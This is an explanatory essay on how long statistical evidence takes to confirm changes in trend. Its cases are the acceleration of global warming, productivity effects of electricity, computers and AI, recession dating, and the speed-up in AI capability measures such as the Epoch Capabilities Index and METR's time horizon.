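### Persistent noise and unknown dates

The rule assumes that each year's fluctuation is independent of the last one. In practice a warm year often follows another warm year, partly because the oceans release heat slowly. This is autocorrelation, and the simplest model of it is

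εₜ = φεₜ₋₁ + Zₜ,

where εₜ is this year's deviation from the trend, φ is the share of last year's deviation that carries over, and Zₜ is new noise. If φ is 0.5, neighbouring readings partly repeat each other. Over a long series the variance of the fitted slope is then (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), or three, times as large as with independent noise of the same size.

The rule also assumes that the observer knows when the change would have started. Someone who tries every possible date and keeps the one with the largest difference will often find a large difference by chance. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, measured this effect by simulating 100,000 temperature series in which warming never sped up. To keep false alarms to one in twenty, they had to require a change of 3.1 standard errors, compared with 2.0 for a date fixed in advance.

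Applied to the rule of thumb, with σ = 0.1 °C and Δ = 0.01 °C a year, these complications have the following effects:

| Situation | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Independent noise, known date | 17 years |
| The same, with half the noise | 11 years |
| Unknown date | 23 years |
| Autocorrelation of 0.5 | 24 years |
| Unknown date and autocorrelation of 0.5 | 33 years |

In the extreme case, each year's shock moves the level permanently. The standard error of the growth rate is then σ/√n, and the wait becomes (2σ/Δ)², or 400 years with the same numbers.

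This matters for the Industrial Revolution because economists disagree about how far shocks to output are permanent. Crafts estimates that growth in total British output rose from 0.69% to 1.32% a year during the eighteenth century. Suppose harvests, wars and other shocks moved output by 3% in a typical year. With perfect yearly accounts, an observer could have confirmed the faster growth in about ten years if the effects of these shocks were temporary, but would have needed about ninety if they were permanent.

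An analyst who ignores autocorrelation will report breaks sooner but will also report more false ones. If φ is 0.5, the true standard error is 1.7 times the one calculated for independent noise, so a test designed to raise a false alarm one time in twenty raises one about one time in four. For example, Beaulieu and colleagues fitted a model that assumed independent noise to HadCRUT, a British record of global temperature since 1850. The model placed breaks at 2000 and 2012, in addition to the well-known one in the 1970s, with faster warming after 2012. But its errors were strongly correlated from one year to the next, and the two later breaks disappeared once the model allowed for this.

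### Has global warming sped up?

Since the 1970s the world has warmed by about 0.2 °C a decade. In the 2000s and early 2010s many people thought warming had paused around 1998, but statistical studies found no significant change in the trend. After the record heat of 2023, people began to argue about whether warming had sped up instead.

Beaulieu and colleagues looked for changes in trend in four temperature records up to 2023. They used changepoint models, which describe a series with straight lines and let the slope change at dates chosen to fit the data. Every extra changepoint improves the fit, so the method applies a penalty for each one. In the simplest version with joined lines, a new changepoint is kept only if it makes the 174 yearly readings since 1850 at least 174 times as probable. The researchers found a changepoint between 1967 and 1973 in all four records, and none after that.

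The researchers then asked how much faster warming would have to be for their test to detect the change. In HadCRUT, the most likely date for a change was 2012. Temperatures rose by 0.0187 °C a year up to then and 0.0286 °C a year afterwards, an increase of 53% in the rate. The standard error was 0.0065, so the change was about 1.5 standard errors, too small to detect even if the date had been known beforehand. To reach the 3.1 standard errors needed for detection, the rate would have had to increase by 107%.

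Their standard error is smaller than the rule of thumb would suggest, because they required the two lines to meet. With m years before the change and n years after it, the standard error is then about

√3 × σ × (1/m + 1/n)^(3/2).

Using their noise estimate of 0.097 °C, 43 earlier years and 11 later ones, this gives 0.0065, as they found. The formula also shows that a short record before the change limits what an observer can learn by waiting. The table gives the smallest increase in the warming rate that their test could detect in HadCRUT:

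| Warming speeds up in | Data to 2024 | Data to 2030 | Data to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 2010 | 84% | 58% | 39% |

For a change in 2010, another 16 years of data would more than halve the increase in rate needed for detection. For a change in 1990, the extra data would help much less, because the series starts in 1970 and so has only 21 years at the old rate. The rate would have had to increase by 133% in 2015 for the change to be detectable by 2024.

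Beaulieu and colleagues write that a change of about 35% in the rate of warming around 2010 would become detectable in about 2035. This seems slightly optimistic, since in their own simulation a change must reach 39% to be detectable even in 2040. They also acknowledge that a smaller change might already have happened. The year 2023 was hotter than 99% of what their model predicted from earlier years, but one unusually hot year is weak evidence that the rate of warming has changed.

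### Removing the noise

Two years later, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, reduced the noise instead of waiting for more data. Much of the yearly fluctuation has known causes: El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, large volcanic eruptions, and small changes in the sun's output. Other instruments measure all three, so Foster and Rahmstorf could estimate their effects and subtract them. They wrote temperature as

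x(t) = g(t) + c_V V + c_N N + c_S S + ε,

where g(t) is a smooth trend, V is volcanic haze, N is an index of Pacific sea temperature, S is the number of sunspots and the c's are the sizes of their effects. Each influence acts with a delay of some months, which they also estimated. They drew a first smooth curve through the data, used the three influences to explain the remainder, subtracted their effects and repeated the process until the results settled.

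Five temperature records from 1970 to 2024 were tested for a curved trend and for a changepoint. On the original data, neither test reached 95% confidence. On the adjusted data, every record showed a curve with more than 98% confidence and a changepoint in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99%. The estimated rate of warming since then was 0.34 to 0.42 °C a decade, and about 0.35 in most records.

The formula for joined lines shows why the adjustment could make so much difference. With the original noise, an increase from 0.19 to 0.34 °C a decade over 11 years is about 2.3 standard errors, below the threshold of 3.1. If the adjustment halved the noise, the same increase would be about 4.6 standard errors.

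The 98% confidence level means that steady warming would produce such strong signs of acceleration less than one time in fifty, if the assumptions about the noise are right. Some coverage overstated this, including Hindustan Times' *Absolutely certain that global warming has accelerated in past decade*, which reports it as 98% certainty. The present rate of warming is also less certain than whether the rate has changed. Under the curved model, it is only 0.25 to 0.29 °C a decade, and Foster and Rahmstorf point out that the two models cannot both be correct. When they left out 2023 and 2024, the changepoint was significant in only two of the five records.

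### The objections

The climate scientist Nathan Lenssen considers the methods generally sound but has two reservations. In *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026), he points out that the unadjusted temperatures still show no detectable acceleration, and that the tests treat the adjusted series as exact. Nobody knows precisely how much El Niño raised the temperature in a particular year, and an error in that estimate could look like a change in the trend. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that they may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024.

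Robert Lund, a statistician who worked with Beaulieu on the earlier paper, also objected that the tests leave out this uncertainty. Asked whether warming had suddenly sped up, he said, "There is no statistical evidence of that," according to Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'*. His own paper had suggested that including El Niño in the model would allow earlier detection, so he was objecting mainly to how Foster and Rahmstorf handled the adjustment.

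Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, addressed part of this objection by estimating the trend together with the effects of El Niño and the sun, so that the test accounts for uncertainty about the size of those effects. With data to the end of 2025, he still found significant acceleration in all five records. But if El Niño's effect isn't proportional to the index of Pacific temperatures, his model has the same weakness as Foster and Rahmstorf's.

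Vera-Valdés also raised a problem that none of the other tests had corrected for. Temperature data arrive every month, and people can test for acceleration each time. If they announce it the first time a test detects it, a false alarm is much more likely than with a single test. He therefore repeated his test on records ending in each month from 1990 to 2025, and set a higher threshold to allow for all 432 attempts.

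| Record | First significant, each test on its own | First significant, allowing for repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
| GISTEMP (NASA) | March 2016 | September 2023 |
| NOAA | May 2017 | July 2023 |
| ERA5 | December 2017 | July 2024 |
| HadCRUT | December 2019 | not by the end of 2025 |
| Berkeley Earth | July 2023 | not by the end of 2025 |

The correction delayed confirmation by between six and seven and a half years in the three records that passed. Without the adjustment for El Niño and the sun, none of the five records passed at any date. The strict threshold suits someone who has been watching all along and would have reported a change in any month, but it is arguably too strict for someone who decided in advance to look only once, at the end of 2025.

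If warming did speed up in 2013 or 2014, confirming it took about ten years with the best-adjusted data, and it was still unconfirmed in two major records after twelve. The date is also doubtful, because Vera-Valdés proves that a changepoint test, given enough data, will find a break even in a series that speeds up smoothly. The statistical model in Liu's study of frozen lakes also tended to find such breaks. Warming may therefore have sped up gradually, with 2013 being only the point where two straight lines best fit the curve.

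Looking at regions separately might shorten the wait, since a global average mixes places where warming has sped up with places where it has not. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (Bugajski, Pedersen and Vera-Valdés, 2026) divides the world into 2,592 cells and estimates the probability that warming has accelerated in each. If warming had sped up nowhere, chance alone would put roughly 10% of cells above a probability of 90% and half above 50%. With the full record, about 40% of cells exceeded 90%, mostly outside the tropics, which is much more than chance would produce. The paper also reports early signals in data that stop in 1990, but these are weak evidence because 14% of cells passed 90% and 46% passed 50%, close to what chance would produce.

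### Evidence from outside the series

Knowing a likely cause can also shorten the wait. If scientists had predicted from other evidence that warming would speed up after 2012, Beaulieu and colleagues' test would have required a change of only 2.0 standard errors instead of 3.1. In HadCRUT, that would have lowered the required increase from 107% to about 70%. The prediction must be independent of the temperature record, so the lower threshold would not apply to a date picked because the graph seemed to bend there.

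Cleaner air is a plausible cause of the acceleration, because sulphur pollution reflects sunlight and its cooling effect has weakened. According to research that Foster and Rahmstorf cite, the upward push of human activity on the earth's energy balance grew by 0.4 watts per square metre in the 2000s and by 0.6 in the 2010s, mainly because the air became cleaner. In the climate models that Lenssen examined, the average warming trend rose from 0.18 °C a decade for 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C a decade for 2013–2025. The trends in individual simulations overlap between the two periods, but an acceleration of this size would not surprise a climate scientist. Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University described the result as "finally DETECTING what scientists have long PREDICTED" (quoted in Paddison, 2026, *Scientists are trying to solve the mystery of whether global warming is speeding up*).

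Others want more evidence. In the same article, the climate scientist Michael Mann says there is no evidence of acceleration, and Beaulieu says that only continued monitoring can distinguish a lasting shift from natural variability. Zeke Hausfather of Berkeley Earth told Live Science that most researchers accept a detectable acceleration, but that nobody knows how much of the past decade's extra warming came from human activity. Some of the trouble comes from the word "accelerating". According to EdexLive's *Global warming has accelerated since 2015, study finds*, Piers Forster of the University of Leeds worries that it suggests the rate will keep rising, when it may have risen once and stayed there.

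Warming has probably sped up. The adjusted data and the likely cause support each other, although neither would be conclusive alone. Accepting this conclusion now, instead of waiting until the 2030s for the raw data to settle the matter, means relying on a model of El Niño and on estimates of how much pollution cools the earth. If those are wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too.

A mistaken theory can also lengthen the wait. Ricardo's account of land and diminishing returns implied that growth had to slow down, so an economist who trusted it in 1817 would have needed more evidence to conclude that growth had sped up than someone with no theory.

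## Why do economic statistics register a new technology late?

The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Yoram, *Solow's computer age quote*). In the preceding sentence, which Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues quote in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, he wrote that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan, during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution. American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

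Labour productivity is output per hour. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income. Solow invented this calculation, and people often treat the result as a measure of technical progress.

Part of the answer to his puzzle is that computers were still a small part of the economy. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) reports Daniel Sichel's estimates for 1987 to 1993. Computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and earned 0.9% of national income, while software grew by 15% and earned 0.7%. Weighted by these shares, their growth added only 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth. The small shares explain why computers did not add much, but not why TFP growth had fallen from 1.45% a year in 1929–66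 to 0.04% in 1966–89.

### The electric factory

Paul David, an economic historian, thought people in the 1980s were looking for the computer's economic effects too early. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he compared them with an observer in 1900 who wondered what had become of electricity. Thomas Edison had opened his first power stations in 1881. But in 1899 only about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied about 5% of the power that drove factory machines. The motors' share didn't pass one half until around 1920.

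Factory productivity followed a similar timetable. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, find that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause was probably something they had in common.

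The delay came largely from the design of factories. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. At first, factory owners used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafting, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some energy but left the building as it was. Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, build lighter single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order the work was done. A department could also stop for alterations without shutting down the whole plant.

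Replacing a factory that still worked was rarely profitable, so most owners waited. Electricity from central stations also remained expensive until about 1914–17. Individual firms benefited much sooner than the national figures suggest. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) finds that North Carolina manufacturers that electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity relative to those that did not.

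Rising wages contributed to the surge along with electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganise, and David and Wright doubt that electricity alone would have produced such a jump.

David also warned against using the dynamo's history to predict when computers would speed up growth. His comparison showed that slow growth in 1990 did not prove that computers had failed. But it could not show that growth would surge, because that depended on decisions firms and governments had not yet made.

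### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a factory is an investment, but the accounts don't record much of it as one. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this distorts the productivity figures whenever a technology requires firms to retrain workers and redesign their procedures. The statistics count the wages of the people who do this work but not the value of the skills and procedures they produce.

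A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit of goods a year. The firm adopts a new technology and moves some workers from production to redesigning its procedures. Each year a worker spends on redesign creates an asset worth one unit, which then adds 0.2 units to output every year.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Redesign asset at start of year | Goods produced (measured output) | Goods plus redesign | Growth, measured | Growth, including redesign |
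|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 | −5.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 91 | 101 | −4.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 93 | 103 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 105 | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 106 | 106 | 6.0% | 1.0% |

In year 2, for instance, 90 workers make 90 units and the asset adds one. The number of workers never changes, so measured output per worker falls by 9% in two years and then climbs to 6% above its starting level, roughly in the shape of a J. This apparent slump and boom arises mostly because the statistics leave out the redesign. Output including the redesign rises gently throughout. The final gain comes from the asset that the statistics omit, so TFP, correctly measured, has not grown.

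Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a general formula for the error:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (m − 1) × i × (g_I − g_K).

Here m is total investment, measured and hidden, per dollar of measured investment, and i is measured investment as a share of output. The last bracket is the growth rate of investment minus that of the capital stock. Suppose each measured dollar comes with two hidden ones, so m is 3, and measured investment is 1% of output. If investment grows by 40% a year and the stock by 10%, official figures understate TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points. If measured investment later reaches 2% of output and investment grows by 5% a year while the stock grows by 15%, the figures overstate TFP growth by 0.4 points. The error in TFP growth disappears once the two growth rates are equal, even if much of the investment is still hidden.

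Estimating m is difficult. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices, since they reason that investors will pay for a firm's hidden assets. In their data, a dollar of accumulated research spending is associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value, depending on what else the calculation includes. For a dollar of computers, they cite an older estimate of $11.8, with a standard error of about $4, so the plausible range is about $4 to $20. A stock-market bubble would also inflate the method's estimate of hidden capital.

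They then asked whether AI could explain why American growth slowed from 2.72% a year in 2000–07 to 2.17% in 2010–17. The difference, 0.55% of GDP, was $107 billion in 2017. Firms had invested an estimated $26–39 billion in AI in 2016, so each measured dollar would have to be accompanied by $2.7 to $4.1 of hidden investment, which they call "not implausible". But this accounts for only one year's shortfall, because a constant $107 billion of missing output lowers the level of GDP without changing its later growth. To hold growth down every year from 2010 to 2017, hidden investment would have had to grow by about $107 billion a year, to roughly $700 billion. They acknowledge that AI was too small to explain the earlier years, and the revised abstract describes its effects as "small but growing".

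The results for older technology are more substantial. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that counting the hidden investment in computers and software would raise the level of TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. The figure for 2004 was 11.3%, so official statistics understated growth by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. They had evidently understated growth before 2004 too, which leaves most of the slowdown after that date unexplained.

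The J-curve makes a transformation hard to recognise early. The theory predicts weak productivity growth while firms prepare to use an important technology, but growth is also weak when firms waste money on a useless one. The official figures look the same in both cases until the important technology starts to produce returns.

### Waiting for the figures

Even when statisticians measure the right thing, their first figures can be ambiguous. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when recessions begin and end. Its announcement of 7 January 2008 still listed the upturn of November 2001 as the latest turning point. The committee did not identify December 2007 as the economy's peak until its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008*.

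By then employment had fallen every month since the peak, whereas the GDP estimates showed a slight fall in the last quarter of 2007, rises in the next two quarters and a slight fall in the third quarter of 2008. Later estimates were much worse. Statisticians first reported that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the final quarter of 2008, and eventually revised this to more than 8%.

The committee's announcement of 20 September 2010 and *Official BCDC Announcements*, a list kept by one of its members, Jeffrey Frankel, give the following delays:

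| Turning point | Announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 months |
| Trough, November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 months |
| Peak, December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | about 12 months |
| Trough, June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 months |

The National Bureau of Economic Research's dating committee announced the start of the 2001 recession within days of its end. These delays overstate how long people were unaware of a recession, because the committee would rather be late than have to correct itself. *Do you see what they see?* (2008), a post on the Atlanta Federal Reserve's Macroblog, said that the committee had "confirmed" the recession, since almost everyone had already noticed it.

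A change in long-run productivity growth is harder to see than a recession, and economists took about five years to accept the pick-up of the 1990s. They now usually date it to 1995 and put growth in output per hour at nearly 3% a year from then until 2004. But as David reports, official data published in May 1998 showed growth of only 0.83% a year for 1988–96, slower than in the 1970s and 1980s. In July 1998 Bakos, reviewing a book on computers for *Science*, wrote that the modest figures puzzled economists. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, was still comparing explanations for the missing growth in March 1999.

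That October, government statisticians began to count business software as investment instead of a running cost, which raised their estimates of past growth. The J-curve calls for this kind of correction. In January 2000, David still described optimistic economists as waiting to see whether the improvement would last. Two months later, Solow told the *New York Times*, "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics." That November, Gordon, a leading sceptic, accepted in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000) that productivity growth had accelerated, but he attributed this mainly to the making of durable goods, including computers, and to investment in computers elsewhere.

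Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had been much quicker, telling Congress in July 1996 that computers and telecommunications had fundamentally changed the American economy. He distrusted the official productivity figures because they fitted badly with other evidence. Profits were rising while prices rose slowly, which is hard to explain unless firms are producing more per hour. His staff also found that official productivity in some service industries had been falling for years, which seemed absurd. Greenspan was right about productivity growth, but it slowed again after 2004, so recognising the change early did not tell him how long it would last.

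### An inflection point announced in 2014

In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT wrote that they were living through an inflection point brought about by computers. They defined this loosely as "a point where the curve starts to bend a lot". They expected the second machine age to replace mental work, as the first had replaced muscle. They illustrated the change with the legend of the inventor who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and twice as many on each square after that. The numbers become astonishing on the second half of the board. But an exponential curve has no particular point where it starts to bend, so the doubling gives no reason to single out the 33rd square, where the second half begins.

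The economist Carlota Perez objected in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2017) that talk of a "second machine age" mistook the middle of a revolution for the start of one. She counts five revolutions since the eighteenth century, the latest beginning with the microprocessor in the 1970s. In her scheme, investors first pour money into a new technology for 20 to 30 years, until a bubble bursts. The recession that follows, which she calls the turning point, lasts from two to thirteen years or more. If governments then adopt suitable policies, the technology spreads through the whole economy in a "golden age" of about two decades. She compared 2017 with the 1930s.

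Brynjolfsson and McAfee could look for precedents only in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, while Perez could draw on four earlier cases. But her scheme is so flexible that it would be hard to refute, because the recession can last any length of time and, if no golden age arrives, bad policy can be blamed.

American output per hour grew by between 1.5 and 2% a year in the decade after 2014, well below the pace of 1995 to 2004. Syverson (2022) showed in a lecture that growth had slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had suggested that the statistics were missing much of the progress, but Brookings' *The slowdown in manufacturing productivity growth*, a brief by Syverson, cites several studies that found the slowdown mostly real. The announcement of 2014 was therefore at least a decade early about productivity, though it looks much better as a claim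 about what computers would soon be able to do.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to look for an approaching transformation. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, published in 2021), he asked what would have to happen first if computers were going to make growth accelerate without limit.

His answer depends on how easily one thing can be substituted for another. If people can easily replace other goods with information goods, they will spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and this fast-growing sector will come to dominate the economy. If they can't, computing's share of spending will shrink as its price falls, and growth will depend increasingly on sectors that remain slow, such as nursing or housing. Likewise, if machines can easily replace workers in production, capital's share of income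 should rise towards 100%, and growth should speed up because machines can make more machines.

If the economy were approaching the critical point, productivity growth and wage growth should be accelerating, capital should be growing faster relative to output, and information technology should be a rising share of the capital stock. Most of Nordhaus's tests failed. The two that passed showed that capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that the critical point was still many decades away.

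These shares change before total output does, but Nordhaus extrapolated from their past rate of change. A machine that could suddenly replace many more kinds of worker would make it easier to substitute machines for workers, and his data could show this only after firms had begun using the new machine.

### What interest rates might reveal

Investors have a reason to act before the statistics move. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023, and later in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, that long-term interest rates should therefore reveal whether they expect transformative AI. In the standard theory of saving,

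r = ρ + γg,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and ρ is impatience, including the yearly risk of death. People who expect to be far richer have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Either expectation should push rates up. With γ equal to 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% implies a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

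At the start of 2023, the American government could borrow for thirty years at about 1.5% above inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that investors did not expect transformative AI within that time. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates.

Interest rates rise less than the formula suggests if investors are unsure that growth will jump. Suppose growth might jump from 2% to 30% after twenty years. If investors were certain of the jump, the thirty-year rate would be 12.3%. If they gave it a 10% chance, the rate would rise only from 3.0% to 3.3%, and even at 50% it would reach only 5.1%. The rise is small because a bond's price is an average over possible futures, and money is worth most in the futures where growth stays at 2% and people are poorer. Ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide a rise of 0.3 percentage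 points.

Critics also question the theory. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would lower rates. A trader who is sure of disaster has little use for profits that arrive just before it, and one who expects a boom in twenty years may run out of money while waiting. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term rates tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Under the simple theory, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. It could also mean the theory leaves out something important about who expects to gain from AI.

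### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect had begun to appear in the productivity statistics. New figures showed that American employers had added about 400,000 fewer jobs than first reported, while output had kept growing. He estimated that productivity had risen by 2.7% in 2025, almost double the average of the previous decade, and suggested that the rising part of the J-curve had begun. His evidence included projected output growth at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter. Later that month, the first official estimate put it at 1.4%. That difference alone lowers output growth over the four quarters of 2025 by about 0.6 percentage points.

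Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, took the opposite view that month and applied Solow's remark to AI. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, partly supported him. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may not notice small gains. Using AI can also mean anything from giving a few employees a chatbot to redesigning the business, which is the equivalent of a factory moving from group drive to unit drive.

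One year of strong productivity growth proves little. If growth typically varies by 1.5 points from year to year and the shocks are permanent, a rise from 1.4% to 2.7% would take about five years to confirm, by the rule of thumb for detecting a change. Brynjolfsson himself wrote that several more periods of strong growth would be necessary. Even a confirmed rise would not show how much of it came from AI, because firms also produce more per hour when they stop hiring or add other kinds of equipment.

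Brynjolfsson has also bet Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. The bet avoids some of these difficulties because they agreed on the quantity and the deadline in advance. By late 2025 the average was within a few tenths of a point of that threshold.

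## Has AI progress changed speed since 2023?

Researchers can test a new AI model within days of its release, whereas Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon must wait until 2030 to settle their bet on productivity. The two main series based on such tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, have both risen faster since 2024 than before. In November 2026 METR reported a further speed-up inside Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI's help with research.

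### How the two measures work

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and a terrible one both score close to 0%, while a good one and an excellent one both score close to 100%. The ECI gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

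score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have an α of 1, and one model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, this model is 2 units above the easy test and 1 unit below the hard one, so the tests are 3 units apart. An old model that scores 50% on the easy test and a new model that scores 73% on the hard one are then 4 units apart, although they have no test in common.

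The formula contains no dates, so it does not force capability to rise steadily. But it treats ability as a single number, which is not quite right. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI set the index's scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

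METR starts from people. It records how long skilled workers take over a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for each model:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, but the model may finish much sooner.

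The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues' capability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But both measures depend heavily on programming and similar tasks, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI fitted a line with one change of slope to the best ECI score at each date. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take two and a half years at the old rate and 16 months at the new one. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, which leaves little more than a year of good data from before the change.

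Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The change appears larger in METR's own figures from January 2026, which give a doubling time of about 196 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. The data-visualisation site Globaia, using METR's data up to April 2026, gives 129 days for models since 2023.

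| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 129 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

None of these rows compares a period before the change with one after it, because each row includes all the later models. A single jump in ability can also make a trend look steeper than it is. If a quantity jumps by J halfway through a period of T years, the jump adds 1.5J/T to the slope of a straight line fitted to the whole period. For example, a quantity that rises by 10 points a year, with one 5-point jump halfway through a two-year period, will seem to rise by nearly 14 points a year.

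A jump could also explain why the fitted break in the ECI falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, even though Epoch AI connects the speed-up with these models. The fit uses two lines that have to meet, so it cannot show a jump. If reasoning models started three points above the old line and then improved by 15 points a year, their line, extended backwards, would meet the old one in about April. The fitted date is therefore poor evidence that anything happened that month.

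METR's researchers noticed the change first, reporting in March 2025 that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four during 2024. Their report came five months after the break Epoch AI later found in the same series, or about fourteen months after the change if it began at the start of 2024. Ho and colleagues reported the break in the ECI at the end of 2025, about twenty months after its fitted date.

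The ECI took longer mainly because Epoch AI had not built it in 2024. But having the index earlier might not have helped much. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend as of the start of September 2024, it only slightly underestimated the following year's models.

### Eight curves

As von Foerster's population formula showed, a close fit to past data does not guarantee good predictions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, therefore compared eight curves by how well they predicted later models:

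| Curve | Formula | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | can jump and change once |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a breakpoint | can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | rises as a power of time |
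| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

The study applied them to four measures. The first was the ECI. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, for which a single line already means exponential growth in task length. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth came from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

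Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models only, starting with four or five, and checked its predictions against the later ones. It then added the next model to the early group and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the following six months, a period chosen in advance.

The release schedule could also have distorted the results, since a company that releases models more often can appear to improve faster. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that used only record-setting models, one that used only the main numbered releases of three companies, and one that interpolated the days between records. All four led to the same main conclusions. Epoch AI also tested each winning curve by repeatedly removing data points, and counted as a rival any curve that came out ahead in at least 5% of these trials.

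Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictor was a model that treated reasoning models separately, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did about as well on each measure, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't show whether it reached a new steady speed or keeps accelerating. In a later analysis, Epoch AI puts the ECI's rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

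The reasoning split also has an unfair advantage, because the analysts chose it already knowing that reasoning models mattered. An observer in September 2024 could have started a new trend line with OpenAI's o1 without waiting for a statistical test, but would have had only one or two points to fit it to. The same observer would presumably have started new lines for several inventions that made no lasting difference.

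WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and have no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted those conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could easily have missed a change.

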